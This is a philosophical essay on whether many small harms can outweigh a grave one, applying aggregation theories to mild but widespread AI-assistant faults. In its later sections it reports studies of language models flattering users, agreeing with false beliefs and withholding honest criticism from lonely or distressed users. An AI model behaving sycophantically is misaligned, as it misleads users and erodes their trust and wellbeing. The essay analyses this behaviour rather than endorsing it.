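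| Rüger | 532 | 95% (headaches) | 32% (paraplegia) | 64% |
| Luptakova and Voorhoeve | 389 | 71% (nail disease) | 13% (paraplegia) | 25–33% |
| Kneer and Viehoff | 77 | 94% (cysts) | 68% (meningiomas) | 26–29% |

The last three surveys asked what someone should do and included a truly minor harm. In each, a large majority said that harm should not outweigh a death. People agree much less about serious harms. This evidence counts against full aggregation as an account of common sense, but it does not clearly favour partial aggregation over anti-aggregation. Outside Rüger's sample, only a minority gave both standard verdicts.

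Luptakova and Voorhoeve did not expect that 44 per cent of their participants would give answers that fitted none of the three families of view. This was mostly because these participants gave equal priority to curing 100 people of the fatal illness and curing 100 of paraplegia. Some had rated the two conditions as almost equally bad, and the share of partial aggregators is 25 or 33 per cent depending on how one classifies them. But 29 per cent of the whole sample gave the two groups equal priority despite rating the fatal illness as clearly worse.

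Luptakova and Voorhoeve suggest that some of these people may think like Taurek, who held that a bystander may take the side of anyone who could permissibly save herself. If so, they probably do not share his view about the number of victims, because participants rejected it in the runaway trolley experiments that Kelman and Kreps report in *Playing with Trolleys*.

### A headache as a tie-breaker

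In their second experiment, Kneer and Viehoff adapted Kamm's sore throat case. Sally has one dose of antidote and comes to a fork in a jungle path. Ms Smith, on the left, and Ms Jones, on the right, will both soon die of cobra bites. Ms Jones's husband has a mild headache that will pass in half an hour, and Sally also has an aspirin. Participants could send Sally left, send her right or have her toss a coin. A second group read the same story, except that the husband had caught a disease that would give him a mild headache about once a week unless Sally treated it immediately.

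The results covered 109 people. Among those who read about the single headache, 55 per cent chose the coin. When the headaches would keep returning, only 22 per cent chose the coin, and 67 per cent sent Sally to Ms Jones and her husband. Some people might have chosen the coin because they did not want to choose between two lives, but that would not explain why so many fewer chose it when the headaches would return.

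Kneer and Viehoff conclude that the first result counts against local relevance, which implies that the unmatched headache must decide who lives. They think Hart's view has this problem too, but his lower cut-off for breaking ties is meant to exclude trivial harms, so his view fits the results rather well. In the first experiment, 82 per cent said that no number of knees that ached every day could outweigh ten deaths, yet here two thirds let one man's weekly headaches decide between two lives. Different people took part in the two experiments, so this is only weak evidence that people use a lower standard for ties. Such a standard would fit less well with the view of Steuwer, who would let Ms Smith veto the weekly headaches if they are irrelevant to a death.

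### What people think they must give up

The third experiment was about Voorhoeve's explanation of relevance, which holds that a claim counts against a stronger one if the person who has it could permissibly put it ahead of the stronger one. Voorhoeve had proposed a test of whether people think this way. If they do, those who believe they must give up a finger to save a stranger's life should also say that no number of lost fingers outweighs a lost life, and those who believe they may keep the finger should say that enough lost fingers do.

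Kneer and Viehoff asked 138 people whether a hospital near a sawmill should save one patient with a head injury every three months or reattach many severed fingers. Sixty-six per cent said it should save the life no matter how many fingers were at stake. The same people then imagined that they could rescue a stranger from a burning building only by injuring themselves, and chose the worst injury they would be morally required to accept, on a scale from no injury to anything short of death.

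The two sets of answers were only weakly related. Among those who would never trade the life for fingers, 41 per cent thought they need not give up even one finger to save the stranger, compared with 60 per cent of those who would make the trade. So about six in ten people in each group answered as Voorhoeve's explanation predicts, where guessing would produce about five in ten. Kneer and Viehoff say in their discussion that they found no significant difference between the groups, but the difference in these percentages was statistically significant. The correlation across the whole scale narrowly missed the usual threshold.

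The burning-building case also differs from Voorhoeve's test, in which someone can treat either her own illness or a stranger's. In the burning-building case, the rescuer must break in and get hurt. People may think they have a weaker duty to get hurt helping others than to leave their own illness untreated. Kneer and Viehoff also acknowledge that Voorhoeve's argument is about what people are morally permitted to refuse to give up, so surveys of what people believe is permitted cannot refute it.

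### Compromises between groups

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared what they call a utilitarian and a contractualist rule. Their study is about dividing benefits among groups with different preferences, not about headaches and lives. Participants chose the "best compromise" among three proposals from a health department, each of which would help three equally large groups by different amounts. If the groups' benefits are *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, the utilitarian rule selects the proposal with the largest sum, and the contractualist rule, which comes from the theory of bargaining, selects the one with the largest product:

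*u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃ or *u*₁ × *u*₂ × *u*₃.

For example, one proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for the first group and $101 for each of the other two, while another cuts it by $51 for all three. The first has the larger sum of savings (203 to 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201).

When the rules disagreed, 54 per cent of answers followed the product and 17 per cent followed the sum. With charts, 67 to 76 per cent followed the product, even when the chart showed the totals. Without charts, people may have found the figures hard to follow, since only 42 per cent chose the best proposal when both rules agreed on it.

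Moore and colleagues gave the same problems to language models. GPT-4 preferred the product even more strongly than people did. But in one of the two sets of problems, it usually did no better than chance when the rules agreed. The smaller models resembled people even less. Developers have since replaced all these models with much more capable ones, so the results don't show how current systems would respond.

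The preference for the product is evidence that people dislike very unequal divisions, but not that they reject full aggregation. Maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, so the rule gives extra weight to those who get least, much as prioritarians do, but enough small gains can still outweigh a large one. Suppose that one proposal gives one person 100 units instead of 1, and another gives everyone else one per cent more than they would otherwise get. The second proposal has the larger product if there are at least 463 other people, whereas under Scanlon's contractualism no number of people would make it preferable.

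### How far the answers can be trusted

Kneer and Viehoff's figure of 58 per cent comes from 77 participants, so its margin of error is about eleven points either way, even if the sample is representative. All the participants were American, and Kneer and Viehoff warn against generalising to other societies. Most of the surveys gave people little time to reflect on an unfamiliar question, and Voorhoeve notes that inconsistent answers are common.

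It is also hard to know what people mean when they say that no number is enough. Some may be expressing a moral conviction, and others may dislike treating a life as something to be traded or find the question offensive. Many of Kneer and Viehoff's participants refused every trade, including the one between meningiomas and damaged knees, in which nobody dies. Answers that give two groups equal priority are similarly ambiguous. In Damschroder and colleagues' research, 43 per cent gave such answers when the question was about who would benefit more, but only 12 per cent did when it included a reminder that the other group would go untreated. People who were outraged by the idea of rationing were more likely to give equal priority. Luptakova and Voorhoeve asked participants for their reasons, but think that discussion and interviews would reveal more.

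Even a clear and considered majority could be wrong. Norcross expects people to reject the conclusion of his chain argument, so finding that 94 per cent reject a similar trade doesn't show which step of the argument is false. The finding matters more to partial aggregators, who use the verdict on headaches as evidence for their theory. Their case would be weaker if only philosophers shared that verdict.

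A common judgement would also count for less if it came from a poor grasp of large numbers. Voorhoeve considers a suggestion by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll that each additional person saved feels less important than the one before. This would explain the judgement about headaches only if the total felt importance of curing them had an upper limit. Research on how people picture numbers does not support such a limit. Young children tend to place 3 halfway between 0 and 10, as if on a logarithmic scale, but a logarithm has no upper limit. Older children place 3 in roughly the right position.

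Voorhoeve proposes distinguishing the explanations by asking the same people to choose between saving one life, treating many moderate ailments and treating far more minor ones, two options at a time. Someone who follows the relevance view may choose in a circle. Someone whose sense of importance levels off as numbers grow would not, because each option would feel just as important whichever option it was compared with. Circular choices would therefore be evidence against the idea that people simply stop noticing large numbers, although a full aggregator could still regard those choices as a mistake.

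## Small harms repeated many times

In Kneer and Viehoff's cobra experiment, far more people based their choice of which woman to save on the husband's headache if it would return every week. Each headache was equally mild, so these people were presumably adding up the headaches he would have over the years. Almost every theory of aggregation allows this. The separateness of persons is no objection when one person bears all the harms, so someone who refuses to add up the headaches of a million people can still add up one person's headaches and treat the total as the size of that person's claim.

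### Adding up within one life

Suppose an AI assistant begins each conversation with a needless compliment that takes the user three seconds to read. She would hardly notice this once. But if she has 2,000 conversations a year, she loses 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes. In general, a loss of *s* on each of *k* occasions comes to

*ks*,

provided that every repetition costs the same. She might learn to skip the compliments, in which case the true total is lower. Or the flattery might gradually make her less careful about checking her own work, and then the later compliments do more harm than the earlier ones.

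Trivial harms repeated to the same person can add up to a reasonable complaint without adding up to a grave one. Someone who lost an average of 16 seconds a day would lose about 100 hours, or four days, over sixty years. On a relevance view, that loss might be weighed against another person's week of illness, but it would still be too small to weigh against a death.

Scanlon calls this kind of adding intrapersonal aggregation and points out that it applies to agents as well as victims. A duty to rescue drowning children is a small burden for most people, but it could be a heavy one for someone who often walks past a pond where children play unsupervised. For victims, he cites Derek Parfit's example of pollution. One polluting act may shorten other people's lives by less than a minute each, but when many people pollute, each victim's losses add up.

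### Parfit's argument from repetition

Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, argued against the view that we should save one person from a year of pain rather than save any number of others from one minute of the same pain. He did so by adding up the harms within a single life. Suppose each of a million and one people will suffer a year of pain unless we spare her, and sparing her would give each of the million others one extra minute of pain. If we compare people one at a time, a year easily outweighs a minute, so we should spare each of them.

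Suppose we make the same choice once for each member of the community. Everyone avoids a year of pain but suffers a million separate minutes, one for each of the other people we spare. A million minutes is about 694 days, whereas everyone would have suffered for only 365 days if we had spared nobody.

We can state the result more generally. Let *G* be the harm that each person avoids when her turn comes, *s* the harm she suffers at every other turn, and *N* the number of other people. When everyone has had a turn, they are all worse off if

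*Ns* > *G*.

This is also the point at which a full aggregator would say that the small harms outweigh the large one. But we reached it by adding only the minutes that each person suffers herself, which anti-aggregationists allow, without adding one person's pain to another's. The argument is just as awkward for partial aggregators, who think that a minute of pain is too small to count against a year of it.

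Taking past suffering into account does not help. Halfway through the series, everyone has had about 500,000 minutes of pain, but the next person in line also faces another year of it, so she still has the strongest claim.

A critic might doubt that a million scattered minutes of pain are worse than one unbroken year. Parfit avoids this doubt in another version, where each choice gives one person an extra year of life instead of giving a million others an extra minute each. Extra minutes at the end of a life form one continuous stretch, so a person who received a million of them would live almost two years longer.

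### Whether the series shows that each choice is wrong

A reader of *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012), a blog post defending Parfit's argument, objected that a series of choices can be wrong as a whole without each choice being wrong. Giving someone fifty doses of Tylenol in fifty minutes is wrong, but giving him one dose is not. The blogger replied that the doses interact, since the effect of the second depends on whether the patient has had the first. The value of sparing Bob a year of pain does not depend on whether we also spare Jim. If the choices are independent and alike in every relevant way, they should all be right or all be wrong.

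The reader accepted that the consequences were independent, but suggested that the number of repetitions could still affect which principles people can reasonably reject. This gives contractualists their best reply, which is to compare a policy of always sparing the one person with a policy of never doing so. In Parfit's community, everyone suffers for 694 days under the first policy and 365 under the second, so everyone has reason to reject the first. But if the choice arises only once, nobody loses more than a minute, and we should still spare the one person. The answer depends on how often each person must bear the small harm, not on how many people bear it at the same time. Contractualists can therefore still say that we should rescue Jones from the transmitter room, as long as such accidents are rare.

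They cannot keep that verdict by relying only on each person's prospects. If everyone has the same small chance *q* of being the one in need, the policy gives each person an expected benefit of *qG* and an expected loss of *qNs*. Because *q* cancels out, the policy improves everyone's prospects only if *Ns* is less than *G*, however rare the accidents are. With a large enough audience, a policy of leaving Jones where he is would give everyone better prospects.

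Judging whole policies also makes the verdict depend on which choices we group together. Suppose that in a population of a million, 20,000 people a year face a year of pain, and nobody faces it twice. A policy spares them by giving everyone about 20,000 minutes of pain a year, or 139 days over ten years. Someone spared in that decade is still 226 days better off, which is more than anyone else loses, so she has the strongest claim and the policy should continue. Over thirty years, however, the policy gives everyone 417 days of pain and spares nobody more than 365. A government that judged each decade separately would renew the policy every time, although after thirty years everyone would be worse off than if it had never begun.

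A contractualist could answer that we should consider people's whole lives, because a claim is ultimately about how someone's life goes. That is less arbitrary than choosing a decade. But we would still have to decide how broadly to describe the policy, which might cover only this kind of pain or every case in which many people make a small sacrifice to save one person from a grave harm. Full aggregators avoid the problem because they get the total for thirty years by adding the totals for the three decades.

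Parfit's solution was to let people appeal to the number of people affected. In *Responses* (2017), he imagines that doctors can give one person twenty more years of life or give a thousand other people five more years each. He argues that the thousand could reasonably reject a principle favouring the one, because together they would lose 5,000 years. Many partial aggregators would agree with him about this case, since five years of life is a serious loss even compared with twenty, whereas a minute of pain is tiny compared with a year. The example therefore does not settle how far aggregation should go.

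### Why Scanlon assesses principles

Scanlon has independent reasons for judging general principles rather than single acts. One is that harms and sacrifices add up within a life. Another is that people want security, meaning justified confidence about how others will treat them. We want people not to enter our homes uninvited, and we also want to be able to count on that. Similarly, a promise would be worth little if the promiser could break it whenever someone else would benefit slightly more.

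Scanlon uses this idea to answer another of Parfit's objections. In Parfit's example, Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. If we compare only these two losses, White seems able to reject any principle that lets Grey keep the organ. Scanlon replies that we must ask what life would be like under the alternative. People would have to give up an organ whenever someone else would gain more from it, so White could not count on keeping the new one. This weakens White's objection to letting people keep their organs.

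The same reasoning supports judging Parfit's series of choices as one policy. Each member of the community is spared the grave harm once and bears the small harm a million times, and she should consider both together. Security might also help justify rescuing Jones, since people have reason to want to be sure that nobody would leave them in agony so that others could watch football, even if each of them is unlikely ever to need rescuing. It is hard to say how much that assurance is worth, and Scanlon admits that including such reasons makes his theory less clear.

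### Harms that arise only from many acts together

In Parfit's series, one agent makes every choice and can see where the series is leading, but often many people each contribute a little without coordinating. Shrader-Frechette (1987) discusses another of Parfit's cases, in which a thousand men can each contribute a pint of water for a thousand wounded men to share equally. Each pint adds only a thousandth of a pint to anyone's ration, too little to notice. But an essay on small harms in The Philosophical Salon points out that if imperceptible benefits did not matter, nobody would do wrong by keeping his pint, even if every man kept his and the wounded got nothing.

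Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, gives a contractualist account of such cases. Kahn calls a harm essentially aggregative if it results from many uncoordinated acts and is worse than the sum of the wrongful harms that we can attribute to each act separately. There are three kinds:

- *Threshold cases:* serious harm occurs when the combined effect of the acts passes a certain level, as when greenhouse gases push the climate past a tipping point.
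- *Insignificant difference cases:* no single act makes the outcome noticeably worse and there is no exact threshold, but many acts together do serious harm. In Parfit's best-known example, a thousand people each turn a dial that slightly increases the electric current running through a victim.
- *Compound cases:* harm occurs only when different kinds of act combine.

Kahn imagines a case in which twenty people release chemical A into a lake, thirty release chemical B and forty release chemical C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but together they produce a gas that kills six people. Parfit's account places the duty to hold back on the smallest group that could have prevented the deaths, here the twenty who released A. Kahn objects that this fails if even one of the twenty ignores the duty, and that it is unfair to burden them alone when the other seventy contributed in much the same way.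 The dial case may have no smallest group.

Kahn prefers a principle, based on the work of the philosopher Julia Nefsky, that people should avoid contributing to a serious harm when it is likely but not yet inevitable and enough people holding back could prevent it. All ninety people at the lake would then have a duty to hold back. Because this is demanding for everyone, Kahn treats it mainly as a temporary measure. The longer-term duty is to help create or maintain institutions that can prevent the harm reliably and distribute the burden fairly. Scanlon now makes a similar point about pollution. In his view, breaking a fair existing rule is wrong even if the effects are trivial. If no such rule exists, people should help establish a common one, not just follow a rule of their own.

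None of this requires adding up harms to different people. Although the causes are small, each of the six people at the lake loses her life, so each has as strong a claim as anyone could have. Kahn's cases therefore show that trivial acts can matter a great deal, but not that trivial harms to separate people can outweigh a grave one.

### One answer, one user's year or the whole policy

A developer that trains an AI model makes one decision that affects how the model answers everyone, so it is closer to the agent in Parfit's series than to the people at the lake. The developer can assess a mild fault at several levels, as the table shows for the needless compliment. The figures assume that 100 million people use the assistant and each has 2,000 conversations a year.

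| What the developer assesses | Loss |
|---|---|
| One answer | 3 seconds |
| One user's year | 100 minutes |
| The policy, person by person | 100 minutes for each of 100 million people |
| The policy, as a total | About 19,000 years |

On almost any view, it is a mistake to judge answers only one at a time, because this ignores how small harms add up within one person's life. The developer can judge the policy as a whole without having to judge it by the total in the last row. A contractualist, for example, judges a policy by how each person would fare under it.

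*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Because people with many different needs may send the same message, it describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like *policies* than individual choices". It suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the message. If they ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas, most are probably curious or concerned about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can probably answer. Claude should be more hesitant if they ask for step-by-step instructions for making the gas.

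Anthropic adds that Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. Claude may help with other tasks even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because they could do little harm or because the remaining users would benefit greatly. Anthropic also thinks that thinking in terms of policies can help when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. Each request may seem acceptable even if the whole sequence is not, which is the same grouping problem that arises in Parfit's series.

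The exercise specifies whose interests Claude should consider, but not how to combine them. Full aggregators and anti-aggregationists could both use it and reach different answers. Anthropic lists a harm's severity and the number of people affected among the things Claude should weigh, but gives no formula for combining them and generally prefers good judgement to strict rules.

Imagining 1,000 people who each send one message also would not reveal the 100 minutes that each user loses to the compliments. One would have to imagine a single person sending 2,000 messages. Other parts of the document address effects over time. Anthropic wants Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing, and to avoid flattering them or encouraging them to rely on it in ways that are not in their interest. Anthropic is also concerned that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own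 views could have an outsized effect on society. That harm is more like Kahn's cases than like the lost minutes, because less variety in people's opinions may not significantly harm any one of them.

### When a few people bear most of the harm

An average loss of 100 minutes per user can result from very different distributions. Suppose 5 per cent of users have 20,000 conversations a year, about 55 a day, and the rest have about 1,050. The average is still 2,000 conversations and the total loss is the same, but the heavy users now bear half of it. Each of them loses 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours, while everyone else loses about 53 minutes.

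Suppose the developer must choose between removing the compliments and fixing a different fault that would make one person lose 60 hours, or 3,600 minutes. A full aggregator who counts every minute equally would remove the compliments under either distribution. An anti-aggregationist would fix the other fault in both cases, because even a heavy user loses much less than 60 hours. A partial aggregator's choice can depend on the distribution. With a relevance cut-off of one quarter, a loss must be at least 900 minutes to count against the 3,600. If everyone loses 100 minutes, none of those losses count, however many users there are. If the losses are concentrated, the heavy users' losses do count, and four of them together outweigh the other person's.

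Even a full aggregator may care how concentrated harms are, because an hour lost to someone who has already lost sixteen may do more damage than an hour lost to someone who has lost none. The harm is also worse if the people who lose most from one source lose most from others too. The Philosophical Salon gives the example of an employer's drug test that wrongly identified black employees as drug users slightly more often than white ones. Such errors might roughly even out over a lifetime if they fell on people at random, but when many institutions make small errors that disadvantage the same group, its members bear them repeatedly.

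## What each view says about a mild tendency in a widely used AI model

Developers often train AI models to sound friendlier, but this training can also make the models less accurate and more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used another model to rewrite 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations more warmly without changing their content. They trained five language models on the rewritten answers, then asked each original model and its warm version the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

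The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The abstract gives a much higher range of 10 to 30 points. The warm models' error rate was 11 points above the originals' when users stated a false belief, and almost 12 points above when users said they were sad. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, neutral versions of the same answers. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so warmth itself seems to be responsible for the extra errors.

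In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models with human advisers to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much, in advice about personal matters. On everyday questions, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. In 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by readers to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

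Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. On a seven-point scale, those whose model took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people read a single reply about an imaginary conflict. In all three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality.

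Neither study shows how much lasting harm a typical user suffers. Ibrahim and colleagues tested models on benchmark questions and did not observe users. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately after one session, so we don't know whether anyone lost a friend, or whether the effect fades or builds up over months of use. They also compared replies that approved of the user's behaviour with ones that disapproved, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves.

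Laboratory tests may also not reflect what the public encounters, because most researchers access models through an API, whereas most users have a consumer app. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared the two for four models and found that the apps were generally more sycophantic. On one measure, however, DeepSeek was more sycophantic through the API, where it sided with both parties to the same conflict 82 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent in the app.

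Not all of these tendencies are mild. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a severity scale whose lowest level covers soft framing and slanted tone, which may influence a user's understanding without clearly reinforcing a false belief. A needless compliment is mild in this sense, but a wrong answer about medicine may not be. A tendency can also be mild on average because it makes bad answers only slightly more common. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that putting a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across fourteen models. To compare the three views, we need to know what each user loses. A rise in the error rate does not measure this, so the four cases that follow use invented losses as illustrations.

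### A mild benefit for just as many people

Suppose a billion people use an assistant with a warm manner. Each user gets some pleasure from the warmth, worth *b*, and loses *h* because the answers are less accurate. With *N* users, a full aggregator keeps the warm manner if

*Nb* > *Nh*.

The *N* on each side cancels, so the verdict is the same for a billion users as for one. An anti-aggregationist reaches the same verdict without adding anything up, because each user can weigh her own gain against her own loss, and no user's claim competes with another's. A partial aggregator reaches it too, since there are no competing claims to exclude. The verdict is also the same on all three views if half the users get the benefit and the other half suffer the harm, because the groups are equal in size and the one with the larger individual claims also has the larger total.

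The views can disagree when the harm is concentrated. Suppose the warm manner gives 900 million users pleasure worth two minutes of their time, but makes the other 100 million lose fifteen minutes each. The gains total 1.8 billion minutes and the losses 1.5 billion, so a full aggregator would keep the warm manner. Under pairwise comparison, a loss of fifteen minutes takes priority over a gain of two, so the developer should remove it. A partial aggregator with a relevance cut-off of one quarter would also remove it, because a gain would have to be worth at least 3.75 minutes to count. On Liao and Lim's version, which has a fixed threshold, all of these claims are trivial, so the developer may keep or remove the warm manner.

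Some evidence suggests that the harm is uneven. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to judge the behaviour of people who had posted about their conflicts online, then presented the same posts as the user's own. When addressing the writer directly, the models withheld 28 to 46 per cent of the critical judgements they had made before. Most withheld more when given information about the user's emotional state, especially loneliness or distress. Lonely or distressed users may therefore get less honest feedback than others, though they may also value the warmth more.

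Some of the harm may fall on people who do not use the assistant. If a sycophantic model persuades someone not to apologise after a quarrel, the other person goes without the apology. Her claim competes with the user's, and she gets none of the pleasure of being flattered that might offset her loss.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Higher ratings are some evidence that people enjoy sycophantic replies, but someone may rate a reply highly because it misled them. Some agreement is also appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human ratings and found that people only modestly preferred the more agreeable of two answers, often in cases where the user was right. A developer who made a model disagree more in general would lose some of this appropriate agreement.

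The developer may not have to choose between warmth and accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, though they say whether this would work is an open question. If it did, users could keep the benefit without the harm, and the developer would only have to decide whether the improvement was worth the resources it required.

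### A fixed cost of correction

Suppose a correction costs *C* in total, however many people use the model, and saves each of *N* users a loss of *h*. A full aggregator makes the correction if *Nh* is greater than *C*, and so tolerates the fault only if

*h* ≤ *C*/*N*.

A full aggregator would tolerate less loss per user as the number of users grows. Suppose correcting the tendency takes 10,000 hours of staff time, and an hour of staff time counts the same as an hour lost by users. The table gives the largest tolerable loss per user over the whole time the model is in service.

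| Users | Largest tolerable loss per user |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 hours |
| 1 million | 36 seconds |
| 100 million | 0.36 seconds |
| 1 billion | 0.036 seconds |

The needless compliments that take 100 minutes a year from each of 100 million users add up to more than 16,000 times this limit. A full aggregator should therefore be much less tolerant of a small fault in a popular assistant than of the same fault in a program with a thousand users.

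American courts make a similar comparison when they decide whether someone has been negligent. Under the Hand formula, a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. If *N* people each face the risk, the expected loss is *NPL*, and the tolerable expected loss per person is *B*/*N*. McKenna and Hartzog (2026), who discuss the formula in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, point out that the burden can also increase with the amount of the activity. Suppose a correction makes the assistant slower, which costs each user *c*. The total cost is then *C* + *cN*, and the tolerable loss is

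*C*/*N* + *c*.

As the number of users grows, this falls towards *c*, not towards zero. If the slower assistant wastes a minute of each user's time, it is not worth using to remove a fault that wastes thirty seconds, even with a billion users.

A very low limit raises two other difficulties. Nobody would notice a loss of 0.036 seconds, so a full aggregator has to decide whether it is a harm at all. Someone who thinks unnoticeable losses are not harms would stop lowering the limit at the smallest loss a user could notice. It is also impossible to estimate *h* that precisely. With a billion users, an error of one second in the estimate changes the total by about 32 years. Where it is unclear whether a tendency does users any net harm, a full aggregator has good reason to improve the measurements before correcting the tendency.

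*N* makes no difference under pairwise comparison. The developer compares the largest loss any one user suffers from the fault with the largest burden the correction would place on any one person. The answer therefore depends on how the burden of the correction is divided among people. Suppose staff could instead spend the 10,000 hours on a feature that would save a million people 36 seconds each, also 10,000 hours in total. The next table shows what the developer should do for three versions of the fault, again using a relevance cut-off of one quarter.

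| The fault | Full aggregation | Anti-aggregation | Relevance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user loses 2 minutes | Build the feature | Correct the fault | Build the feature |
| A billion users lose 10 seconds each | Correct the fault | Build the feature | Correct the fault |
| A billion users lose 5 seconds each | Correct the fault | Build the feature | Build the feature |

Anti-aggregation is a poor guide in this case. It is hard to believe that staff should work for 10,000 hours to spare one person two minutes, or that they should leave a fault that affects a billion people because each of them loses slightly less than someone else would gain. The usual reason for protecting the person with the strongest claim is that she has a great deal at stake, which isn't true of anyone here.

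The relevance view does better in the first two rows, but its verdict in the third looks just as odd, because the developer would save 10,000 hours in total and leave users to lose about 158 years. However, this verdict comes from the fixed ratio, which partial aggregators don't have to use. Plausibly, I may keep five seconds of my own time even if giving them up would save a stranger 36 seconds. If so, the five-second losses count under Voorhoeve's test of what a person may put first, and partial aggregators should agree with full aggregators when every claim is trivial. By the same reasoning, the two-minute pleasures would count against the fifteen-minute losses in the warmth example.

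Paul Ohm, whom McKenna and Hartzog quote, thinks we might feel more compelled to prevent a small harm to a million of one platform's billion users than the same harm to ten of another platform's ten thousand, even though the rate of harm is one in a thousand on both. His judgement fits full aggregation. It also fits partial aggregation if the harms are serious enough to be weighed against the burden of preventing them. An anti-aggregationist has no reason to treat the platforms differently if the strongest individual complaint is the same on each.

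### When the correction gravely harms a few users

Suppose an assistant's excessive agreement wastes one minute a year for each of a billion users. The developer could correct this by making the assistant blunter, but some lonely users would then stop confiding in it during a crisis, and ten of them would die each year as a result.

A billion minutes is about 1,900 years, or roughly the time left to 48 people who each have forty years to live. A full aggregator who adds up lost time would therefore make the correction as long as it was expected to cause fewer than about 48 deaths. On the relevance view, the lost minutes count for nothing against a death, so the developer should leave the assistant as it is even if it has a hundred billion users. An anti-aggregationist would also leave it as it is.

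The figure of 48 lives depends on counting a minute spent dealing with a bad answer as a minute of life lost, even though the user is still alive during that minute and at worst mildly annoyed. If the annoyance makes the minute only a tenth as bad as losing it, the total falls to fewer than five lives, and a full aggregator would reject a correction that killed ten people. A full aggregator would still have to accept that correction if the number of affected users were large enough.

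The comparison changes if nobody knows which users will die and all billion face the same risk. Each then has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of death, which for someone with forty years left is an expected loss of about 13 seconds. The correction saves each user a minute, so it improves every user's prospects, and a contractualist who judges *ex ante* would approve it. This contractualist would withdraw approval at 48 deaths, as would the full aggregator who adds up lost time. Those who judge *ex post* would still reject the correction because it is almost certain to kill someone.

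In this example, however, lonely users in a crisis face nearly all of the risk. If there are 100,000 such users and ten of them will die, each has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death, which is an expected loss of about 35 hours in exchange for a minute. These users have a strong complaint even *ex ante*. A contractualist who saw only the average risk would miss this complaint, so a developer who wants to justify the correction to each user has to find out how the risk is distributed.

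The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it does not clearly favour either option. The developer would contribute to some deaths by making the assistant blunter, but the lost minutes also come from its own product. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it would still have to compare minor harms that the developer causes with grave ones.

A developer might avoid the conflict by making the assistant blunter for most people and leaving it unchanged for anyone who seems to be in a crisis. That would protect the ten, but it could leave the tendency in place where it does the most harm. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, information that a user was lonely or distressed was especially likely to make the models withhold criticism. If such a user is about to act on a false belief, an assistant that avoids contradicting her may do her grave harm.

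### When the tendency gravely harms a few users

Suppose that the tendency gravely harms one user in ten million. Cheng and colleagues note that news reports and earlier research have linked sycophantic AI to self-harm and suicide, but their experiments do not provide a rate, so one in ten million is another invented figure. A tendency that is mild on average could cause such harms in several ways. For example, suppose that a billion people each ask one medical question a year, and that warmth training raises the error rate by the 8.6 percentage points that Ibrahim and colleagues measured on their medical questions. That would add 86 million wrong answers a year. If one in a million of those answers led to a grave injury, 86 people a year would be gravely injured.

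If each user has a one-in-ten-million chance of suffering a grave harm, there is only about a one-in-a-thousand chance that anybody among ten thousand users will suffer it. With a billion users, we should expect about a hundred victims. Scale therefore matters even to anti-aggregationists who judge *ex post*. They never add the victims' complaints together, but with that many users, somebody will almost certainly end up with a grave complaint.

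If each user faces a one-in-ten-million risk of grave harm, a model with 100 million users has ten expected victims and a model with a billion users has a hundred. A full aggregator would therefore think the larger model ten times as harmful. To an anti-aggregationist, the strongest complaint against each model is the same, and growth stops making a difference once at least one victim is almost certain. The chance of that is already above 99 per cent at 50 million users. For *ex ante* contractualists, scale makes no difference at any point, because each user's risk is the same however many others there are.

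Whether the developer should correct the tendency depends on what users would lose. Suppose the grave harm is death and each victim would otherwise have lived another forty years. The hundred deaths then mean 4,000 lost years of life, or an expected loss of 2.1 minutes for each user. If each user's enjoyment of the tendency is worth one minute of life a year, the developer should correct it on every view. If it is worth three minutes, the total benefit is about 5,700 years, and each user's prospects are slightly better with the tendency. A full aggregator and an *ex ante* contractualist would then keep it. Partial aggregators and anti-aggregationists who judge *ex post* would still correct it, because they hold that no number of minor pleasures can justify a death.

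The *ex ante* argument for keeping the tendency again assumes that the risk is spread evenly. If only users with a particular vulnerability are in danger, their prospects are much worse than the average user's. If a user's existing condition already determines that the tendency will kill her, she is what Steuwer calls doomed, and on his view the tendency would be impermissible, as it is on the *ex post* view.

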